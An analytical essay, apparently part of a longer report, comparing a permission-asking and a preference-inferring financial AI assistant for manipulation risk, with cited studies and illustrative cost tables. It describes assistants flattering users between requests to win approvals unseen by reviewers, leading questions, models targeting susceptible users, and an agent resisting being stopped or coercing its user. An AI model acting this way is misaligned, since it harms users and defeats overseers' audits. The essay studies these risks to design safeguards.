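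*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested that relationship with 10,101 people. In its finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to a model that argued for one of them, and divided the money again. They were then led to believe they could invest a small real bonus in their chosen mix. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. The model changed people's minds and got them to commit the bonus more often than the cards did. Explicitly instructing the model to use manipulative tactics made no significant difference to either outcome, but it made the model better at strengthening views people already held.

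In the conversations about public policy, manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. The two versions changed beliefs and behaviour about equally, so a low count of manipulative cues is poor evidence that an assistant has little influence. The cues may still be harmful, since they may work on some people and put off others.

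### Tests of the assistant alone

Developers can use HumanAgencyBench to test, before release, how well an assistant avoids manipulating users' values. One language model writes the users' messages, and another scores each reply, starting at ten points and deducting for faults on a list. Sturgeon and colleagues ran 500 messages on each of 20 models from 2024 and 2025. The average score was 41.6 per cent, the highest average among the six qualities the benchmark measures. Meta's models averaged 56.2 per cent and Anthropic's 23.3 per cent, the lowest of any developer.

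Anthropic's models did best on the benchmark overall. One of them, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9 per cent for asking clarifying questions, compared with an average of 12.8 per cent. So in practice a model can have one of the two qualities without the other. Almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit, lowered the Claude model's score for asking questions.

The grading is only slightly less subjective than it may seem. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people mark a sample of replies from all parts of the benchmark. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grading model's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58. A typical person's agreement with the others was 0.32, so people also disagree about what supports a user's agency.

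The benchmark also doesn't test for the drift that worries critics of version I. Each test is a single message in which the user states an unusual value outright, and an assistant that recommends the money does so openly, so the user can reject the advice. An assistant that accepted every stated value, then spent a year making Ana slightly fonder of simple plans, could get full marks. Sturgeon and colleagues expect many effects on agency to be subtler and slower than a benchmark of this kind can capture. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* argues more generally that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes her mind, so a test without humans can measure attempts but not effects. The paper also reports more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated users than in those with real people, which suggests that simulations can mislead about the attempts too.

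### Records for an agent that infers

The developer of version I could make it easier to inspect by storing its estimate of Ana's wishes in words. Many recommender systems represent a user as a list of numbers that people can't interpret. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines a system that writes a profile in plain language, so that users can delete a wrong inference or add a preference. It tries to reproduce an earlier finding that such profiles can predict people's ratings at least as well as their raw reviews do. If that finding holds, a readable profile need not make the assistant perform worse.

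A readable profile is of limited use to Ana if she can't see how the assistant uses it. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant complained that his assistant told him which memory it had updated but not which one it had used. Another had to start again in a new environment because the assistant kept returning to an old instruction. Explanations can also fail. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), Schott, Hienert and Kern watched seven people shop for laptops with a chatbot that could explain its rankings. Several liked the idea of the explanation, but it caused the study's most serious usability problem.

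For agents in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging how retrieved information influenced each decision and letting users inspect what an agent did for them. For version I, the most useful records would be those in the table.

| Record | What an auditor could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every dated version of the profile, with the message that prompted each change | Whether the assistant misread Ana, and whether changes tend to follow its own remarks | Influence from many small remarks over a long period |
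| The profile entries behind each transfer | Which estimate moved the money | Why Ana's wishes changed |
| Ana's answers to the same neutral questions every few months | How far her wishes have moved | Whether they would have moved anyway |
| A random group of customers whose assistant keeps no profile and gives only neutral information | How much of the average change the assistant caused | Influence on a few people |
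| The training objective and its optimization horizon | Whether training rewarded influence | Whether any influence occurred |

The random group would be the hardest to provide, since the developer would need thousands of customers and would have to give them a plainer service. The records also create a privacy problem that version P mostly avoids. A dated history of Ana's fears about money is more sensitive than a list of transfers, and it would be very useful to someone who wanted to manipulate her. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends keeping records minimal and giving users, developers and auditors different views of them.

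If Ana could edit the profile, she would be more likely to correct the assistant's mistakes than to discover its influence on her. If it wrongly concluded that she dislikes shares, she would notice and delete the entry. But if it had spent six months making her dislike them, the entry would be accurate and she would leave it. An entry dated before the change would help more, because she could compare it with her present view and ask what had happened in between.

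The developer could go further and require Ana's agreement before an important change to the profile takes effect. The auditor would then have the date, the wording of the request and Ana's answer for each of these changes. But version I would now be asking for permission, and would have the same incentive as version P to choose the wording that gets a yes.

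## The arguments over which design is riskier

When version I asks Ana to approve changes to her profile, it combines the two designs. Most people who have taken a side would accept some combination, but they disagree over whether the AI should ask or infer by default. Their reasons often have more to do with mistakes, attention or control over future systems than with manipulation, so many of the arguments relevant to manipulation were made for other purposes.

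### The case for asking

Requests for permission are few, the person can refuse them, and each leaves a record that somebody else can check. The power to refuse matters even when the agent has judged the person correctly. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, describes a perfect employee who is quite sure the boss deep down wants a holiday. The employee still asks before arranging a month's cover, because the boss would probably dislike having someone else decide, even if the decision fulfilled a deep desire. By the same reasoning, Ana could resent version I for selling her fund without asking, even if it was right that she would be glad to sell.

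Herd prefers instructions mainly because developers then don't have to specify human values precisely before they build a powerful system. The people in charge can find out what they want as they go, correct the system and stop it.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) is stricter about today's products. It proposes that, by default, an agent may not start a task on a user's behalf, and that it may never express preferences for her. If the user is away when the agent needs instructions, it must either bring the decision to her or decline the task. This rule would prevent version I from treating Ana's silence or past behaviour as evidence that she would have said yes.

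### The case for inferring

An agent that infers preferences doesn't need permission to act, so it gains nothing from persuading someone to approve a particular request. The best-known defenders of this approach are Stuart Russell and the research group he founded, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Their model is the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at first what they are. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains it with a babysitting robot that thinks the children's mother wants it to take them to the park. When she barricades the door and screams at it not to, the robot changes its estimate and stays at home. It doesn't have to ask her anything, because it treats whatever she does as evidence of what she wants.

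That should also make the robot less dependent on any one answer. If Ana approves a sale late at night without reading the request, version P sells. Version I can weigh the same click against months of messages in which she said she wanted to hold the fund for her retirement. There is also a practical argument. According to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, agents built on language models routinely meet kinds of data nobody anticipated, so methods designed around a handful of scenarios cannot cover them.

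The best recent evidence for inferring preferences concerns how badly people describe what they want. In Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 267 American adults made 13 choices between two lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices. Their bonuses could depend on the AI's decisions, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw the original choices and another saw the instructions, and the researchers counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted.

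| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The advantage of choices over written instructions is only about 0.4 of a choice in 13, but the AI could already predict 65 per cent of choices without knowing anything about the person. Seeing the person's choices added nine points, and seeing their instructions added six. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided the choices were not easy ones. Instructions written by Claude did almost as well as the choices, so text can convey preferences, and the participants' difficulty was in putting theirs into words. The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4.

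Results varied widely between people. Choices were the better predictor for 46 per cent of participants and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Participants also chose which of the two copies would act for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. A developer who let Ana choose between describing her wishes and being observed could not count on her to know which would serve her better.

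The experiment compares two ways of informing an agent that then acts alone. Neither copy of Claude asked for permission, so it does not compare version P with version I. When version P asks Ana about moving $300 on Friday, she decides whether to allow a specific transfer, which is closer to choosing a lottery than to writing instructions. A standing grant is a general instruction about cases the person hasn't seen yet, so the result may count against standing grants more than against single requests.

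The participants also made their choices without any influence from the AI that predicted them. An assistant that had already shaped Ana's wishes could match them even better, so a high match rate is not evidence that an agent has not influenced someone. The AI that saw people's choices was wrong 26 per cent of the time, and at that rate version I would make about five of Ana's 20 transfers against her wishes. That estimate is probably too high for routine transfers, since most of the lotteries were hard or designed to produce inconsistent choices, and the AI was right 99 per cent of the time on the easy ones.

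Knowing someone well also makes it easier to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI cannot learn people's values without also learning their irrationalities. The AI may mistake an irrationality for a value and optimize for it, or it may exploit the irrationality.

Ellis and Huang's results show how closely the two kinds of knowledge can be linked. Some participants made choices that standard theory counts as inconsistent, such as preferring a sure payment to a gamble but switching to the gamble when both became proportionally less likely. The AI that saw people's choices had no significant advantage among participants who showed none of these patterns, but its advantage was about six points larger among those who showed all four that the experiment could detect. Choices were therefore most useful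 for predicting people with quirks that an adviser could exploit. If version I learns that Ana overvalues certainty, it can respect that preference or describe every product it wants her to accept as guaranteed.

### Trust built between requests

The main objection to the claim that asking confines manipulation pressure to the requests is that Ana's answers also depend on her opinion of the assistant, which she has formed over weeks of conversation. An agent that benefits from future permissions therefore has a reason to cultivate her trust even when it isn't asking for anything.

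Suppose again that version P earns one point for each completed transfer and that Ana approves 80 per cent of plain requests. Suppose also that the assistant sends 24 other messages before each of the 20 requests, and that it can include in each message a compliment or a reassurance that raises her chance of approving every later request by 0.04 percentage points. By the last request, her chance of approval would be about 99 per cent. Over the year, the assistant would gain 24 × 0.0004 × (20 + 19 + … + 1), or about 2 points, without slanting any request, so a reviewer who read only the requests would not find the manipulation. This gain is half of the four points it could gain from slanted wording, and comes to about 0.004 points per message, also about half of version I's 0.008.

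Whether training produces this behaviour depends on *credit*, the share of a later reward that training assigns to an earlier action. The compliments receive an average reward of 0.004 points if each message gets credit for all the approvals that follow it, and a tenth of that if it gets credit only for the next approval. The pressure stays confined to the requests themselves only if messages between requests get no credit for approvals.

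A developer can set up training that way and still reintroduce the credit by selecting between versions. If the company tests several versions of the assistant and keeps the one whose customers complete the most transfers in a year, it also selects for everything that version does between requests. Carroll and colleagues showed for recommender systems that repeated retraining on long-term results can have the same effect, even when the system chooses one step at a time. Neither a rule against slanted requests nor a fixed form would prevent this, because Ana's trust in the assistant would still affect how she answers.

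*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests that structural rewards of this kind matter more than what a developer tells an agent. It tested language models in six multi-agent environments. In some, manipulation worked through commitments, such as promises, and in others through claims about facts. In the commitment environments, incentives written into the prompt changed behaviour only when they introduced a new reward, and restating the existing goal had no effect. Telling version P that Ana's approval is important may therefore have little effect on its behaviour, while a bonus for keeping her approval rate high could have a large one.

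Herd describes a related problem in a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. An agent that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to resist being stopped, because stopping would leave the task unfinished. The best fix he proposes is to make the agent value the next instruction above the present one. He adds that this might require careful instructions to prevent the agent from coercing its user into giving instructions, since it would depend on the user for the future instructions it values.

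Denying all credit would also remove the assistant's long-term reason to keep Ana's trust. If the assistant warned her about fees or admitted mistakes, it would deserve much of that trust, but training on approvals rewards both earned trust and flattery.

Asking still has an advantage when the pressure spreads to the whole conversation, because the influence must eventually produce a yes, which the developer can count. In the example, average approval over the year would rise from 80 to about 90 per cent. By the formula for comparing approval rates, an auditor could detect this rise with about 200 requests from customers whose assistant chats with them and 200 from customers whose assistant only sends requests. The auditor could not tell from the comparison whether the rise came from deserved trust or flattery, but would know to read the conversations between requests.

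### Checkpoints for an agent that infers

Checkpoints can concentrate some of the pressure on version I at particular decisions, while conversation can spread out the pressure on version P. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, users sort an agent's tasks into tiers, for example by how serious or reversible the consequences are. The agent acts alone in some tiers and refers decisions to the user in others. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate for agents in general, in which fixed rules handle the clear cases and a person decides the rest. According to the paper, a crude classification of risk blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is a burden to maintain.

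For version I, the gate might forbid payments to strangers, allow transfers of up to $300 between Ana's own accounts, and require her approval for anything larger. If four of the 20 transfers were larger, she would have four requests to read, and the AI could not move much money without her noticing, even if it badly misjudged her wishes.

Like an editable profile, these checkpoints would catch version I misreading Ana's preferences more reliably than they would catch it changing them. They would confine the pressure to win her approval to the checkpoints themselves, but wouldn't affect the pressure to shape what she would approve.

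A better checkpoint would show Ana how the pending action fits with what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests one such display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which organizes evidence around the combined consequence of the agent's actions. Compared with a log of the same evidence, the ledger was associated with fewer unsafe approvals, better understanding and faster decisions, but the study was small, so the difference in approval rates is uncertain. The ledger tracks actions and data, and extending it to preferences would be new. The request to Ana might then state that the sale would cut her allocation to shares from 30 to 15 per cent, although in January she had wanted to stay at 30.

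### Questions that change the answer

Some of the criticism applies to both designs, because a question can change the preference it asks about. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* lists suggestive questions among the ways an AI could shift what people want. According to the post, some shifts are acceptable. Someone may doubt an exotic recipe that a cooking AI proposes and end up loving the dish, and an AI that could never cause such a change would be less useful. But a person who sees only radical political content may change their idea of what counts as moderate.

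Riggable learning gives an agent a motive to ask leading questions. A comment in *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* gives the example of a robot that has to deliver wherever a person says. Her office takes more energy to reach than her home, so the robot will force her to say "home" if it can. The remedy, as before, is for the robot to treat her answer as evidence about a wish she already has.

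That remedy does not help if Ana had no preference until the assistant asked. Suppose she has never thought about whether her savings keep up with prices. The assistant asks whether this worries her, and now it does. She answers honestly and the assistant records her answer accurately, but she formed her preference for shares only after the question. This can happen even if the question isn't slanted, because drawing her attention to one concern gives it more weight than the others.

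Version P also influences Ana, because a request to sell a fund suggests that selling now might be sensible. But a request about one transfer on one date gives the assistant less room to shape what she cares about than a conversation about her hopes and fears. Version I needs that conversation, and the uncertainty that makes it ask honest questions also leads it to ask more of them.

### Whether manipulation has a definition

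If asking can change a preference, it becomes hard to say how informing someone differs from manipulating her. Armstrong, in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, argues that no boundary separates manipulation from explanation, though extreme manipulation does differ and ruling it out may help. He adds that the closer an AI's values are to ours, the less it will need to manipulate us.

Byrnes (2026) goes further in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubting that manipulation has any definition precise enough to build into an AI. He argues that people intuitively trace an action back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it, the press seems to come from Bob's will, so we say he manipulated the other person. But this intuition treats a person's will as uncaused, and wishes always have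 causes, such as an empty stomach. The better an AI can predict how events shape someone's wishes, the less sense it can make of the idea that some of them are purely her own.

Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. He expects an AI with both a long-term goal and an aversion to manipulating people to shift social norms gradually towards its goal while regarding this as helpful counsel. He is writing about a future AGI that works somewhat like a human brain, and he declines to draw conclusions about language models. Version I could show a milder form of this pattern if its developer trained it both not to manipulate Ana and to keep her deposits growing.

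He reviews several attempts to rescue the concept. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, had suggested penalizing an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only ultimate values, not plans. In his view, an AI may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it should not tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes conceded in the post that his objection might be an overstatement, but said he had no good idea how to build the distinction into the kind of AI he studies. The distinction helps with some of Ana's transfers. A true warning about a fee changes her plan, while months of stories about people who lost everything in a crash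 may change how she feels about risk.

Byrnes is more sympathetic to an AI that gives people information without trying to bring about a particular conclusion. But he objects that explaining something new and difficult requires caring whether the listener understands it. A commenter suggests that the AI could aim for the person to understand the evidence fully, without aiming for any final belief. In Ana's case, the developer could reward the assistant if she can say how the fund did over the month and over the year, and give it nothing extra if she sells. The assistant would then gain nothing by leaving out the year's figure. However, the reward would not settle which facts she needs to understand, and the assistant could still influence her by choosing them.

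John Wentworth, a researcher whom Byrnes cites, gives a reason to expect that a clean definition of manipulation exists. A general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and it would fail if the part working on one subproblem could overwrite the goals of the others. Successful minds must therefore have some way for their parts to cooperate without manipulating one another, though Wentworth admits that his argument does not show what it is. Byrnes doubts that human minds have separate parts in this sense and thinks that people keep their larger aim in mind while they work on a detail.

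Other commenters would do without a general definition of manipulation. One suggests that an AI need only be honest when it tells people what their plans are likely to lead to, but should get their explicit consent before changing their preferences. This commenter would probably agree to be changed to enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first. Another thinks that consent can turn manipulation into guidance or therapy. Someone points out in reply that a fair number of people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated by the coach or therapist. People who consent to being changed are predicting how they will feel afterwards, and they can be wrong.

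Some proposals also test for manipulation by its results. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* suggests that a process for learning someone's values is honest if her final values do not depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. Similarly, a commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that an adviser is counselling people if the outcome depends on whom he is advising, and manipulating them if everyone reaches the same outcome.

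A developer could try the first test on version I by rewarding one copy slightly more in training when customers prefer deposits and another slightly more when they prefer funds. Customers would then be assigned to the copies at random. If the two groups' preferences moved apart, the assistants were steering them. Because the test compares two assistants that lean in opposite directions, it doesn't require a definition of a neutral one. It would miss any influence that both copies exert, such as making all customers fonder of simple plans.

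Without an agreed definition of manipulation, neither design can rely on an automatic filter to remove it, so people must judge the doubtful cases. Ana or a reviewer can do that far more easily for 20 requests, each with a date and an amount, than for 500 messages. But their standards can drift as well. If assistants everywhere routinely leave out the year's figures, requests without them may come to seem normal.

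### Do what I mean and check

Herd's own proposal, "do what I mean and check", combines the two designs. The agent infers what a person means by her instructions and confirms with her before it does anything consequential. It learns what people tend to mean by what they say, whereas version I tries to learn what a person wants in general.

Suppose Ana tells such an assistant to pay off her credit card faster. It infers that she doesn't want to use the rent money, drafts a plan to move $300 a month, and asks whether that is what she wants. Herd's imaginary employee behaves the same way. When his boss first asks him for a report, he repeats back which report he will prepare, where he will get the information and when he will finish. When his boss tells him to increase sales of one product, he avoids a strategy that would take sales from another, because his boss might not want that.

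The proposal's advantage on manipulation pressure is that every estimate starts from something Ana said. An auditor can compare her instruction, the assistant's reading of it and her answer to the check. Ellis and Huang's results suggest the check is essential, because people describe their preferences poorly but reveal them well when facing a specific choice.

The weak point is that the agent decides when to check. Herd relies on it to estimate accurately how unsure it is about what Ana means. An agent rewarded for completing tasks benefits from being sure, and one that expects a refusal benefits from deciding that the matter is too small to raise. A fixed rule requiring a check above $300 would limit this, but the agent would make more requests. The agent can also influence what Ana asks for in the first place, the problem Yudkowsky described. Herd acknowledges that such an agent might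 manipulate its user into the scenarios it prefers, even if she has ordered it not to pursue them directly. He hopes people will use the agent's help to solve this problem while its abilities are still limited. In the later post, he considers the approach harder than he first thought, but still probably easier than giving an AI human values.

### A year of harm in Ana's case

To compare the designs, one can estimate the harm that each does in a year as

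events × manipulation rate × share undetected × harm per event.

An event is a request in version P and a message in version I. The manipulation rate is the share of events in which the assistant manipulates Ana, and the share undetected is the fraction of those events that nobody catches in time to prevent the harm. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Events | Manipulation rate | Share undetected | Harm per event | Yearly harm |
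|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version P | 20 | 0.05 | 0.5 | $100 | $50.00 |
| Version I | 500 | 0.02 | 0.95 | $5 | $47.50 |
| Version P, 80% of manipulated grants caught | 20 | 0.05 | 0.2 | $100 | $20.00 |
| Version P with five broad standing grants | 5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | $400 | $80.00 |

With these numbers, the two designs are almost equally harmful, and small changes could make either one worse. If each manipulated message cost Ana $6 instead of $5, version I's total would be $57. Version P does less harm than version I in the table only if someone catches more than 52.5 per cent of its manipulated requests. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and at that rate version P's total would be about $86. Participants in Yan's study who had to approve each action blocked about 60 per cent of the excessive ones, which would make the total about $40. Both studies measured how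 often people stop a bad action, and slanted wording may be harder to notice than a bad action.

The first row also assumes that version P manipulates Ana only in its requests. If it also manipulated her in 1 per cent of the other 480 messages, with the same harm and detection as in version I, that would add 480 × 0.01 × 0.95 × $5, or $22.80, and bring the cost of version P to $72.80, well above version I. Even if 80 per cent of manipulated grants were caught, version P would cost her $42.80, most of it from conversation. The advantage of asking therefore depends as much on what the assistant gains between requests as on how carefully Ana reads the requests.

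The manipulation rate is the hardest number to estimate. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found that how much a model manipulates varies with the task. A rate measured on savings requests might not apply to conversations about holidays, or even to requests about a different product.

A single rate also doesn't show how harm is spread among users. In simulations Micah Carroll describes in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, the model targeted only the 2 per cent of users who rewarded manipulation. If version I had 10,000 customers and manipulated them in a random 2 per cent of its messages, each would lose about $47.50 a year. If it concentrated the same manipulation on 200 customers, each of those would lose $2,375 and the rest nothing. The total is the same, but most people would consider the second case far worse.

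The formula counts a detected manipulation as harmless, which is true only if someone stops the transfer or can undo it. Ana can usually move $300 back from a deposit. A sale at the bottom of the market is harder to reverse, because the fund may cost more to buy back by the time an auditor finds the slanted request. A good record reduces the harm from reversible transfers, but with irreversible ones it can only help prevent more of them.

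The formula also covers only one year. A narrow grant that Ana gave under influence expires on its date, while a standing grant can keep doing harm until she cancels it. A changed preference can last longer still, especially if the assistant keeps her from changing her mind. Five years of version I at the same rate would cost her $237.50 even if the influence did not accumulate. By then, she might not consider it a loss. Byrnes notes that someone who has been brainwashed will, by definition, be glad of it, and he would judge an influence by how it looks in advance. Counting $5 of harm per message therefore assumes that her earlier standards are the right ones.

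Finally, one model may advise millions of people, while a human adviser with a bad habit harms only his own clients. At $50 each, a million customers of version P would lose $50 million a year, and the model may send them all the same slanted request in the same week. If 100,000 customers sold $4,000 each of the same fund at once, they would withdraw $400 million, and the fund might have to sell its holdings at lower prices. Part of that loss would fall on investors who had never used the assistant.
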